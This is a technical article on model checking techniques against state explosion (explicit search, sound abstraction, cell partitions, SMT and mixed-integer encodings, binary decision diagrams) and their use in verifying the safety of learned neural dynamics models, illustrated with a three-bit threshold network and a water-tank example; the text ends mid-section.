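# Model checking techniques against state explosion and their use on learned neural dynamics models

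## State explosion and what a learned dynamics model is

Model checking is an automatic method for proving that a system with finitely many states meets a specification. The model checker is a program that takes a description of the system and a statement of what it must always or never do. It covers every state the system can reach and returns either a proof that the statement holds or a run that breaks it. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France developed the method independently in the early 1980s and shared the 2007 Turing Award for it. Chip makers became its most successful users. *Model Checking* (Clarke and Lerda, 2007), a survey of the field, connects this with Intel's recall of many Pentium processors over a design bug. Soon after the recall, researchers showed that formal verification could have found the bug.

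The main obstacle to model checking is state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of states as variables or components are added. Most work in the field since the 1980s has gone into getting around it. Researchers developed the resulting techniques for circuits, protocols and programs, all of which people had designed in parts. A neural network trained to predict the next state of a robot or a chemical plant also has states and steps, so a user can ask the same kind of question about it, such as whether the predicted state ever becomes dangerous from given starting conditions. Whether the existing techniques help answer that question depends on what a trained network has in common with a circuit.

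### Transition systems and safety properties

A transition system is a set of states, some of them initial, with a relation that specifies which states can follow which. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) write it as a triple (S, I, R) of states, initial states and relation, and treat each state as a list of values, one per variable. Clarke and Lerda use the example of an alarm clock with four states: off, on, ringing and snoozed. The relation contains a step from ringing to snoozed but none from on to snoozed, because only a ringing alarm can be snoozed. A state may have several successors, which lets the model represent choices the system does not control, such as whether the sleeper presses the button.

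A path is a sequence of states in which each follows the one before according to the relation. A state is reachable if some path leads to it from an initial state. A safety property is a statement that no bad state is reachable, where the user decides which states are bad. For the alarm clock, one such property is that it never rings and snoozes at the same time. If the property fails, some path leads from an initial state to a bad one, and that path is a counterexample. It is always finite, and an engineer can replay it step by step, which makes it useful for debugging even to people with no interest in proofs.

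### Explicit search and its limits

The most direct way to check a safety property is to visit the reachable states one at a time. The search keeps a table of all states found so far and a list of those whose successors it has yet to compute. Both start with the initial states. The search repeatedly takes a state off the list, computes its successors, and skips any that are already in the table. It checks whether each new successor is bad, then adds it to the table and the list. If any state is bad, the search stops and reports the path that led there. If the list runs empty first, the table holds exactly the reachable states and none of them is bad, so the property holds for runs of any length.

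The table of visited states allows the search to prove that a system has no violations. Without it, the program would follow loops in the system forever and never detect that it had finished. Some tools save memory by keeping only a few bits per state, at the risk of mistaking a new state for an old one and skipping it. These tools can still find violations, but they cannot prove that there are none.

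Time and memory therefore grow with the number of reachable states, which can grow exponentially with the number of components. If n processes run side by side and each has m states, the whole system may have up to m^n states, because any combination of individual states may occur. Ten processes with ten states each can give ten billion. Data has the same effect, since a counter of n bits has 2^n states. Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2005) point out in *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking* that properties are small in practice and systems are huge, so the difficulty lies almost entirely in the size of the system.

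The program that Clarke and Emerson's group described in 1983 checked a simple communication protocol with 20 states. Better languages for describing systems raised this to several thousand states, enough to find subtle errors in small real circuits. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) reported that the explicit methods in the literature could handle at most about 10^8 reachable states, and that the size of the state table was usually the limiting factor. That limit is small, since 27 bits already have more than 10^8 possible combinations.

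Hardware has improved enormously since then, but this has helped less than one might expect. *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025) reports that explicit search on graphics processors can run at hundreds of times the speed of the best tools for ordinary processors. *The fast and the capacious*, which describes one such tool, GPUexplore 3.0, reports a top speed of 144 million states per second on a single card. One of the cards in those experiments has 24 gigabytes of memory. At eight bytes per state, it can hold three billion states, and a search at full speed would fill it in about twenty seconds. A system with 32 freely varying bits has more than four billion states. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a machine with 256 times the speed and memory can handle only eight more bits.

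### Why the worst case stays hard

Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis write in *Model Checking*, their Turing Award lecture, that arguments from complexity theory show state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case, so replacing the table with a cleverer algorithm would not always prevent it. They say the progress of the preceding 27 years came on special types of systems that are common in practice.

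A short description can define a very large system. Demri and colleagues consider a system of k components that move in step. The length of its description is the sum of the components' sizes, while the number of states is the product of those sizes. Researchers have found that, for all the main model checking problems and the usual ways of combining components, checking such a description is exponentially harder than checking a system written out state by state.

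State explosion can be a problem even with only a few components, if they are large. For a fixed number of components k, explicit search takes time of order n^k, where n is the length of the description, so five components take time of order n^5. Demri and colleagues asked whether k could move out of the exponent and into a constant factor in front of some fixed power of n. For the problems they studied, from plain reachability upwards, the answer is very probably no, assuming conjectures that nearly all specialists believe and that belong to the same family as P ≠ NP.

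Each technique helps on systems with a particular kind of regularity, and on other systems it gives no benefit or slows checking down. Burch and colleagues observed that systems with many components often have a regular structure, which suggests a matching regularity in the graph of states. To exploit this regularity, they used binary decision diagrams, which can store a regular set of states far more compactly than a list, and verified models with more than 10^20 states. They also said that the diagrams do not prevent the explosion in all cases. Choosing a technique for a trained network therefore depends on which regularities the network has, and finding them requires looking at how such a network works and where its numbers come from.

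### Neural networks that predict the next state

A neural network is a function built from many copies of a small operation called a unit. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Units that read the same inputs in parallel form a layer. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer gives the result, often as plain weighted sums. Even a few units can compute something useful. For example, a + ReLU(b − a) is the larger of a and b, because the ReLU adds the difference if b is larger and adds nothing otherwise.

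A neural dynamics model is a trained network that takes the current state, and an action if there is one, and predicts the next state. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a path. The network therefore defines the relation of a transition system, in which state t can follow state s if the network outputs t for s under some available action. The user specifies the initial states and bad states, so the same network can be safe for one question and unsafe for another. Even modest models have a large number of states. Ten state variables stored as 32-bit numbers take up 320 bits, which gives about 2 × 10^96 combinations, though how to treat such numbers depends on how the network is encoded.

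The weights come from training. An engineer records many steps of the real system, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. The weights start at random values. The training program runs the network on recorded states and measures the error between the predicted and recorded next states, usually as the average squared difference. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. This basic form of training adjusts the weights only to reduce the error on the recorded data, regardless of how the network arrives at its predictions.

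That is why the weights need not reflect how the system is put together. Take two unconnected water tanks with levels a and b between 0 and 1, each of which loses a tenth of its water per step. The true rule is a' = 0.9a and b' = 0.9b, where the prime marks the next value. Now consider a network with two hidden ReLU units, p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a − b + 1), and with outputs

a' = 0.45p + 0.45q − 0.45

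b' = 0.45p − 0.45q + 0.45

The sums inside the ReLUs are never negative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the network outputs exactly 0.9a and 0.9b, the correct values. But both hidden units mix the two tanks, so the wiring doesn't show that the tanks are independent. A network with one hidden unit per tank would also have zero error, so the error doesn't steer training toward it.

Training also stops short of zero error in practice. The prediction for a might then be 0.901a + 0.002b, which is fine as a forecast, but a model checker that would otherwise treat the tanks separately has to count the 0.002b term as a dependency. The two tanks are also interchangeable, so swapping their levels before a step gives the same result as swapping them after it. Random initialization and a finite set of recordings will generally leave the network with slightly different coefficients for the two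 tanks, such as 0.901 and 0.899. This breaks the symmetry, which has to hold exactly in every state. Rounding the outputs to a coarse grid may or may not restore it.

A further difficulty is that the network's predicted path can enter states that were never recorded. Training doesn't directly constrain the predictions there, but a model checker still has to include those states. It then proves or refutes a statement about the network, and whether that statement also holds for the tanks depends on how accurate the predictions are.

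A trained network may still have separate parts or symmetries, but one has to test for them rather than infer them from the system that supplied the data.

### The three-bit network

A very small network will serve as the running example for all the techniques. Its state consists of three bits, x1, x2 and x3, written as a string, so that 011 means x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1. It has one layer of three threshold units, with weights of 1 and −1, and all bits update at once:

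- x1' is 1 if x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2
- x2' is 1 if x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 1
- x3' is 1 if x1 + x2 − x3 ≥ 1

In every other case the new bit is 0. Eight states are few enough to work out by hand.

| State | x1 + x2 + x3 | x1 − x2 + x3 | x1 + x2 − x3 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 010 |
| 010 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 001 |
| 011 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 011 |
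| 101 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 110 |
| 110 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 101 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 111 |

The states 000 and 111 stay fixed. The other six form three pairs that swap back and forth: 001 with 010, 011 with 100, and 101 with 110. Suppose that 001 is the only initial state and 111 the only bad one. Explicit search puts 001 in its table, computes its successor, 010, and then computes the successor of 010. That is 001, which is already in the table, so the search stops. It has shown that the network is safe after visiting two of the eight states.

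### How hard checking a network can be

The three-bit network is a Boolean network, a type of model that biologists have long used. *Most Permissive Semantics of Boolean Networks* (Chatain, Haar and colleagues, 2018) defines a Boolean network of dimension n as any function from n bits to n bits. Deciding whether one state can reach another in such a network is PSPACE-complete when all bits update at once. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and the complete problems are the hardest in it. All known algorithms for them need exponential time in the worst case.

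ReLU networks are hard to analyze even over a single step. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some input satisfying given linear inequalities produces an output satisfying others. A fast method for this problem would therefore yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output number, and for networks whose weights and biases take only one negative value, zero and one positive value. Rounding the arithmetic to a few bits, as practical implementations do, does not make the general problem easier. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) gives the complexity as PSPACE-hard for such quantized networks with specifications about individual bits.

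Applying a network repeatedly can make verification much harder. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied a ReLU network whose output is fed back in as its next input, as in a neural dynamics model. They showed that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with layers of only four units. Their construction stores the machine's tape as the base-4 digits of a number, using only the digits 1 and 3, so that multiplying by 4 shifts the tape by one cell. One of the four state variables is used only to flag inputs that do not encode a valid tape.

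The difficulty of deciding whether the network can reach a given region therefore depends on how the number of steps is bounded. If the bound T is written in unary, as a row of T strokes, the problem is NP-complete. If it is written in binary, where a short numeral can represent a very large number of steps, the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. With no bound, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in all cases.

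This matters less for actual networks, for two reasons. First, the undecidability requires numbers with unlimited digits, whereas a network running on a computer has finitely many states, so explicit search would finish in principle, even if it took impractically long. Second, the hard networks were deliberately constructed and stretch distances fourfold at each move of the tape. Bournez and colleagues leave the case of trained networks open. They expect that networks that never stretch distances do not reach the two harder levels, but have not proved it.

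### Sound abstraction

If a system is too large to search, one can try to search a smaller one in its place. This is legitimate for safety properties if the replacement is a sound abstraction, which is a simpler system that keeps every behaviour of the original and may add some.

Clarke, Grumberg and Long make this precise with a function h that maps each original state to an abstract state, usually mapping many original states to the same abstract one. If s is an initial state of the original system, h(s) must be an initial state of the abstraction. If the original can go from s to t, the abstraction must be able to go from h(s) to h(t). The abstraction can have extra initial states and transitions and still be sound. An abstract state is bad if any original state mapped to it is bad.

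If the original is unsafe, it has a path s0, s1, …, sk from an initial state to a bad one. The first condition makes h(s0) initial, the second gives a transition from each h(si) to h(si+1), and h(sk) is bad because sk is. The abstraction is therefore unsafe too. This means that a safe abstraction implies a safe original. But an unsafe abstraction does not imply an unsafe original, because a path to a bad state in the abstraction may use one of the extra transitions and correspond to no path in the original. Such a path is called a spurious counterexample.

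In the three-bit network, let h count the ones in a state. The abstraction then has four states, 0, 1, 2 and 3. States 0 and 3 stay fixed, while 1 and 2 can each lead to either 1 or 2. For example, 001 leads to 010, and 100 leads to 011. Starting from 001, whose count is 1, the abstraction never reaches 3, so the original network never reaches 111. The proof uses only the count, not which bits are set. The abstraction can't rule out reaching 101, because it does reach the count 2. This counterexample is spurious, since the network alternates between 001 and 010 forever.

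An abstraction's usefulness depends on how many behaviours it adds to the original system, and abstractions that take little compute tend to add many. One example is the "most permissive" semantics of Chatain and colleagues, in which a bit that is rising or falling passes through an intermediate condition where other bits may read it as either 0 or 1. This semantics keeps every behaviour the Boolean network has under any order of updates, including simultaneous updates. It reduces the complexity of reachability from PSPACE-complete to polynomial time, provided that each bit's rule responds to each input in only one direction. Any dynamics model with a single layer of threshold units meets this condition, because the sign of each weight fixes the direction.

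The three-bit network shows the drawback, because 111 becomes reachable from 001 even though the network itself never reaches it from there. At 001, the rule for x2 gives 1, so x2 starts to rise. While x2 is rising, the rule for x1 may take its value as 1. Together with x3 = 1, that brings the first sum to 2, so x1 rises as well. When both have finished rising, x3 is still 1 and the state is 111.

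## Encoding a trained network as a transition system

Before running any of the techniques, the user has to decide what counts as a state of the network. For the three-bit network, the eight bit strings are the obvious choice. A network that predicts water levels or joint angles works with decimal numbers, which the user can treat as the bits the computer stores, as real numbers, or as boxes in a grid. Explicit search, binary decision diagrams and SAT solvers need the finitely many states that bits or boxes provide. Real numbers suit SMT solvers, which can handle arithmetic over infinitely many states at once.

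### Exact bits

A network whose weights and activations have only a few bits each can be written as a digital circuit. Each bit of the state has one Boolean variable for its current value and another for its next value, and formulas for the network's arithmetic connect the two. In the three-bit network, every unit reduces to a majority vote. The condition x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 1 is the same as x1 + (1 − x2) + x3 ≥ 2, so x2' is 1 exactly when at least two of x1, "not x2" and x3 are true. Similarly, x1' is the majority of x1, x2 and x3, and x3' is the majority of x1, x2 and "not x3". These three formulas define the transition relation exactly, with no transitions added or lost.

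The formulas are this short because the network is binarized. Its weights and activations take only two values, so each unit only has to count, which also makes such networks candidates for decision diagrams. With 8-bit numbers, every connection needs a multiplication. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers forms 64 one-bit products, so a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has about 4.2 million. Roughly half of these products drop out because the weights are constants, but the circuit still has to add the rest in sums of up to 24 bits.

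The formulas must also reproduce how the program rounds and what it does when a sum overflows, or the proof will be about a different network. A quick test is to run the formulas and the program on a few thousand random states and compare the outputs bit for bit. A single mismatch means the encoding is wrong. If a solver can't settle a question about one step of the network, the encoding is probably too large, and the solver is unlikely to settle a question about twenty steps.

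### Real-number constraints

If the state variables are real numbers, the network becomes a set of linear equations with one case split per ReLU. For a ReLU with input z and output y, either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0. An SMT solver accepts this as it stands. A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers, needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z, with l negative and u positive, and a variable d that is 0 or 1:

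y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

Setting d to 1 forces y = z, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that this encoding is exact and needs a variable d only for undecided units, whose input can be positive or negative. For the other units, the bounds already determine the sign of the input. In the water-tank network of the previous section, neither hidden sum is ever negative, so neither ReLU needs a variable d.

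With m undecided units, there are up to 2^m combinations of cases per step. Following the network for k steps takes k copies of the constraints, which raises the limit to 2^(mk). Thirty undecided units and ten steps allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that scaling to large networks remains an issue despite excellent tools.

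The user can count the undecided units before calling a solver. If their share rises from step to step, the bounds are widening and the solver will probably run out of time soon. Linear constraints cannot exactly represent the smooth curves of sigmoid or tanh units, so the user has to enclose each curve between straight lines, which gives an over-approximation.

### Cells of the state space

Dividing the state space into boxes, called cells, produces a finite system but loses exactness. The user splits a bounded region into cells, each of which becomes one abstract state, and adds one more state for everything outside the region. For each cell and action, a bounding method computes a box guaranteed to contain all the network's outputs over that cell. The user adds a transition from the cell to every cell the box touches, and to the outside state if the box extends beyond the region. A cell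 is initial if it contains an initial state and bad if it contains a bad one. The outside state must also count as bad because nothing is known about what follows it. The result is a sound abstraction in which the function h maps each point to its cell.

The water-tank network shows how this adds false transitions. Its first output is a' = 0.45p + 0.45q − 0.45, with p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a − b + 1). Splitting each level at 0.5 gives four cells. In the cell where both levels are below 0.5, the true next levels are 0.9a and 0.9b, so the only real transition leads back to the same cell.

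The simplest bounding method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lowest and a highest value for each unit, layer by layer. Over this cell, p lies between 0 and 1 and q between 0.5 and 1.5. The lowest values of both give a' = −0.225, and the highest give a' = 0.675. The range for b' is the same. This box touches all four cells and extends outside the region, so the abstraction has four false transitions and allows the draining tanks to fill up. Interval arithmetic causes this error by combining the lowest p with the lowest q, although no pair of levels produces both. Bounding each unit by linear functions of a and b avoids the error because the b terms cancel, and the range for a' is exactly 0 to 0.45.

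Exact ranges for each variable still leave some false transitions. Suppose a wide pipe joins the tanks and evens out their levels in one step, so that a' = b' = (a + b)/2. If a starts below 0.5 and b above it, both new levels lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The box formed by these ranges again touches all four cells, but the real levels are equal, so the transitions to the two cells with one low and one high tank are false.

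An abstraction can contain a path that the real system never follows, even if each transition in it is possible from some real state. In the draining network, a level between 0.5 and 1 moves to between 0.45 and 0.9, so a tank in the upper half can still be there after one step. The abstraction therefore has a path that stays in the upper half forever, while every real path leaves it within seven steps.

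Smaller cells reduce all of these errors, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The number of transitions per cell grows too. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021), which applies this method to systems with a neural controller, calculates this number by multiplying together the number of intervals the output box spans in each dimension. In ten dimensions, a box that crosses one boundary per dimension touches 2^10 = 1,024 cells.

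Better bounds are an alternative to smaller cells, but they also have a drawback. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared four bounding methods on simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and braking a car. Each run followed a box of starting states for 20 steps. The width in the table is the gap between the best and worst possible margins by which the system meets its requirement, so smaller is better.

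| Bounding method | Cart and pole: width | Cart and pole: seconds per box | Braking: width | Braking: seconds per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.695 | 0.07 | 1.960 | 0.13 |
| Linear bounds, forward and backward | 0.013 | 0.81 | 0.624 | 1.85 |
| Linear bounds, backward from every unit | 0.010 | 52.87 | 0.231 | 97.69 |
| Star sets (sets described by linear constraints) | 0.010 | 893.65 | 0.205 | 149.29 |

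The faster linear bounds take about ten times as long to compute as intervals and narrow the result on the cart and pole by a factor of 53. The next tighter method takes more than fifty times as long as those linear bounds. It narrows the result only a little further on the cart and pole, but a good deal further on the braking task. Geng and colleagues used the faster linear bounds because splitting a region into cells requires thousands of runs.

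Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) built the largest systems of cells here, in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*. They started with coarse cells and repeatedly split those that contributed most to the uncertainty of the answer. Their trained networks include random noise, which can move the state from any cell to any other with some small probability. Each transition therefore has a lower and an upper bound on its probability, and the answer is a range of probabilities. A two-variable system needed 1,500 states and 65 seconds on a laptop processor, a three-variable car model about 10,000 states and 36 minutes, and a five-variable system with five hidden layers of 100 units about 15,000 states and two hours. Selective splitting matters a great deal in five dimensions, because a uniform grid of 15,000 cells would have fewer than seven intervals per variable.

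An abstraction is too coarse to be useful if most cells lead to most others, or if the outside state is reachable from nearly everywhere. Simulation can also expose bugs in the encoding. If a simulated step has no matching transition in the abstraction, the encoding has a bug.

### A framework for abstracting neural dynamics models

Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, applied the cell encoding to networks that had learned the motion of human handwriting. They first ran each network from random starting points to collect sample paths. Their program then repeatedly took the cell with the longest side and cut that side in half. It kept the cut if the entropy of the samples rose by more than a set threshold. If the two halves hold N1 and N2 of the cell's N samples, the gain is

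ΔH = (N1/N)·log2(N/N1) + (N2/N)·log2(N/N2)

This is 1 if the samples split evenly and close to 0 if nearly all of them fall into one half. The cells therefore end up small where the sample paths are dense, which describes normal behaviour in detail. However, a rarely visited region gets large cells, and for a safety property that region may well contain the bad states.

Yang and colleagues used a verification toolbox to compute a set containing all the network's outputs for inputs in each cell, and added a transition from that cell to any other cell the set intersected. Their examples are small. The networks have 20 ReLU units, and the two handwritten shapes, an angle and a letter P, gave 28 and 27 cells. They checked properties of these systems, such as whether some path from the initial cell reaches cell 12.

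As in the draining tank, many cells have a transition to themselves only because the network moves a short distance per step. Yang and colleagues also departed from sound abstraction by removing such a loop if the sample paths never stayed in the cell for more than 100 samples. Removing it doesn't change which cells are reachable, so it doesn't affect a plain safety property, but it can change the answer to a question about the next step. One of their checks was whether the path always goes to cell 25 next. With loops removed, a positive answer means only that 25 is the next different cell.

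In a follow-up paper, *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems*, Yang, Mo and Xiang (2024) trained a separate small network for each region of the state space. For one set of handwriting motions, they merged 37 regions into 12 and obtained an abstraction with 11 cells. The small networks trained about forty times faster than a single network with 200 units, but their mean squared error was almost four times as large.

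### World models with learned states

A world model is a neural dynamics model that typically learns from camera images or other raw observations and predicts what an agent will observe next. Many world models work on a latent state, a list of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. Some use discrete latent variables, but even these can have too many combinations for a model checker to enumerate. For example, 32 variables with 32 possible values each have 32^32 combinations, or about 1.5 × 10^48. At the 144 million states per second that GPUexplore reached, visiting them all would take about 10^40 seconds.

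World models also commonly carry a continuous memory from step to step. In *AnySafe* (2025), a model for a simple simulated car has 512 such memory variables and 32 random ones. If stored as 32-bit numbers, the memory variables alone have about 10^4932 possible combinations of values. Dividing the state space into cells still leaves too many to check, since splitting the range of each of the 544 variables in two gives more than 10^163 cells. *AnySafe* trains another network to estimate which latent states are safe instead of checking exhaustively, but this estimate is not a proof.

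*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) takes the opposite approach and trains a world model with few enough latent states to enumerate. An encoder network turns each state of the original system into a string of bits. During training, the bits take continuous values between 0 and 1 so that the weights can be adjusted gradually. For model checking, a hard threshold turns each value into 0 or 1. Some bits hold labels such as "unsafe", which the encoder copies directly from the original system. For systems with two to eight continuous variables, the resulting models have between 512 and 16,384 latent states, and a standard algorithm for probabilistic systems can go through all of them.

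The model has to predict the bits jointly. In one small example from that work, a model that treats the bits as independent assigns a total probability of 1/4 to successors labelled both "goal" and "unsafe", although no such state exists. Even with joint prediction, there is only a statistical bound on the average discrepancy between the latent model and the original system. Unlike a sound abstraction, the latent model isn't guaranteed to include every behaviour of the original, so it can miss a rare path to a bad state.

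More recent attempts keep the state small by learning only part of the system. Geng and colleagues train an image model to generate the camera image for each physical state, and use known equations for the motion. The images have 96 × 96 pixels, but they only pass from the image model to the controller within a step, so the state has only two or four variables. For the cart and pole, which has four, the method left 8.18% of the starting region undecided within its time limit. The certificates apply to the system with the learned image model, whose paths in the braking task differed from those with real images by 4.45% of the state range on average.

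Akinwande and colleagues also learn a model of the camera, but add variables for conditions such as lighting, so that a proof covers a range of conditions. On a braking task with colour images, which had no earlier verification results, they settled over 80% of the state space. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) learns the motion itself, for tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block and flying a quadrotor. It trains the network so that bounds on its reachable states stay tight.

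Delgrange (2026) proposes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that agents should build verifiable world models as they learn. The paper, a research agenda, describes current estimates of the error between such a model and its environment as conservative and often tied to a fixed dataset. If an agent finds a new shortcut that the dataset doesn't cover, the model may wrongly predict that the route is safe.

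### Two meanings of "neural abstraction"

So far, the network has been the system to check and the abstraction a finite model extracted from it. The term "neural abstraction" often means the reverse, a network that serves as a simplified model of known equations. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, start from a differential equation ẋ = f(x) + d, which gives the rate of change of the state x. The disturbance d can be anything of size up to δ. They train a ReLU network N to imitate f and then prove, for every x in the region of interest, that

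‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ

The abstraction is the system ẋ = N(x) + d with disturbances of size up to ε. It includes every path of the original system, because the original disturbance and the gap between f and N together never exceed ε.

An SMT solver proves the error bound by searching for a state that violates it. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and training resumes. If none exists, the bound holds everywhere. The ReLUs divide the region into pieces, and N is linear on each piece. Established tools can analyze the resulting piecewise system, though they are rarely built for more than about a hundred pieces. Abate and colleagues chose this method because a grid fine enough for the same accuracy can have far too many cells.

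In *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023) build abstractions from ReLU networks, cruder step functions and smooth sigmoid units. Some of the systems they abstract are themselves defined by a trained network, so one network stands in for another. Someone with a large dynamics model could use a smaller certified network in its place, but would still need to check the smaller one.

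### Real-number proofs and machine arithmetic

Constraints over real numbers describe an idealized network, but the network that runs rounds its results, which can make it unsafe even if the idealized one is safe. For example, suppose a network has a single unit with x' = ReLU(0.5x + 0.5), starts from x = 0, and is unsafe if it reaches a bad state, meaning any state with x ≥ 1. In real arithmetic, x equals 1 − 2^−k after k steps and never reaches 1, so the network is safe. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, x reaches 1 − 2^−24 at step 24, which is the largest number below 1 that the format can represent. The next exact result is halfway between that number and 1, and the usual rule for ties rounds it up to 1, so the network reaches a bad state at step 25. If the network stores x in multiples of 1/16, it reaches a bad state at step 5.

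Quantization saves memory and time by storing the weights with fewer bits, but this changes their values. Rounded to the nearest sixteenth, a weight of 0.98 becomes 1, and a modeled tank that should lose 2% of its water per step never drains. Two machines can also predict different states from the same weights if they add numbers in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 0 from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first.

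Encoding the exact bits avoids the problem, as long as the formulas follow the same order of operations. Alternatively, if the rounded and ideal outputs never differ by more than η in the region, the user can check x' = N(x) + e for every error e of size up to η. This is a sound abstraction of the network that runs. In the example above, any positive η lets x reach 1, so the check correctly fails to prove safety. The verifier must also round its own lower bounds down and upper bounds up, or its boxes may miss some outputs.

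Some verifiers account for rounding only when a result is unsafe. Akinwande and colleagues re-evaluate each unsafe path in higher-precision arithmetic before accepting it, which filters out false alarms. But if the deployed controller runs at the lower precision, a violation that disappears in the recheck may still be real.

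## Computing all reachable states with binary decision diagrams

Explicit search keeps one table entry per state. The alternative is to store a set of states as one Boolean formula that is true for exactly those states. In the three-bit network, the set {001, 010} becomes the formula "x1 is false and exactly one of x2 and x3 is true". Joining two formulas with "or" gives the union of their sets, and joining them with "and" gives the intersection. A short formula can describe an enormous set. For example, "x1 is false" describes half of all states, however many other bits there are.

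This helps only if the formulas stay short throughout a long computation and a program can easily tell when two of them describe the same set. Binary decision diagrams (BDDs) meet both conditions for many functions that occur in practice. A BDD represents a Boolean function as a graph in which the variables follow a fixed order and equal sub-functions are stored only once. *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (Bryant, 1986) gives the standard algorithms.

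### Building and reducing a diagram

Each internal node of a diagram tests one variable and has two outgoing arrows, one for the value 0 and one for 1. To evaluate the function, one starts at the top node and follows the arrows that match the variables' values to a leaf, which holds the result, 0 or 1. Every path tests the variables in the same order, though it may skip some.

The easiest diagram to understand is a full decision tree. In the three-bit network, x1' is the majority of x1, x2 and x3. A tree that tests x1, then x2, then x3 has seven internal nodes and eight leaves, one for each row of the truth table. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, gives three rules for shrinking such a tree without changing the function:

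- Merge all leaves that have the same value.
- Merge nodes that test the same variable and have the same two successors.
- Remove any node whose two arrows lead to the same place, and redirect its incoming arrows there.

If x1 and x2 are both 0, the majority is 0 whatever x3 is, and if both are 1, it is 1. The last rule therefore removes two of the four nodes that test x3. The other two both lead to 0 if x3 is 0 and to 1 if x3 is 1, so they merge. Four internal nodes remain:

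| Node | Tests | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | B | C |
| B | x2 | 0 | D |
| C | x2 | D | 1 |
| D | x3 | 0 | 1 |

Two paths meet at node D, one for x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 and the other for x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. On both paths, exactly one of the first two bits is 1, and the result doesn't depend on which one. Merging paths in this way makes the diagram smaller.

Bryant proved that, for a given order of the variables, every Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram. Two formulas are therefore equivalent if and only if their diagrams are identical, and a set is empty if and only if its diagram is the single leaf 0. Programs usually keep all their diagrams in one shared store, where equal functions share the same root node, so comparing two sets takes constant time no matter how many states they contain.

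Because a full tree has 2^n leaves, programs instead start with one-node diagrams for the single variables and combine them step by step. To compute "f or g", the program starts at the top nodes of both diagrams and takes whichever variable comes first in the order. It solves the problem separately for the values 0 and 1 of that variable, then joins the two answers with a new node, unless a reduction rule makes the node unnecessary. It also records the answer for each pair of nodes, so it never solves the same pair twice. If f has 1,000 nodes and g has 2,000, there are at most two million pairs, which limits both the time and the size of the result. Diagrams can still grow exponentially over a long series of operations, though not in a single one.

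### The order of the variables

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the variables. Bryant uses the example of n pairs of bits and a function that is true if both bits of at least one pair are 1:

a1·b1 + a2·b2 + … + an·bn

If the order keeps each pair together, the diagram has 2n internal nodes, because after each pair it only matters whether any pair so far was true. If all the a's come before all the b's, the upper half of the diagram has to distinguish every combination of the a's, and the diagram has 2(2^n − 1) internal nodes. For 20 pairs, the second order needs 2,097,150 nodes instead of 40.

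Finding the best variable order is a coNP-complete problem, so programs use rules of thumb, such as keeping variables that interact close together. A bad order increases running time and memory use but never makes the answer wrong.

A common variable order for a transition relation puts the current and next values of each bit side by side. In the three-bit network, this order gives a diagram with 19 internal nodes, while testing all the current bits first gives 21. Both diagrams are larger than the eight-row table they replace, and diagrams start to save space only on systems with far more states.

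### Reachable sets by repeated image steps

The transition relation becomes a formula T(x, x'), which in the three-bit network is the "and" of the three majority votes from the previous section.

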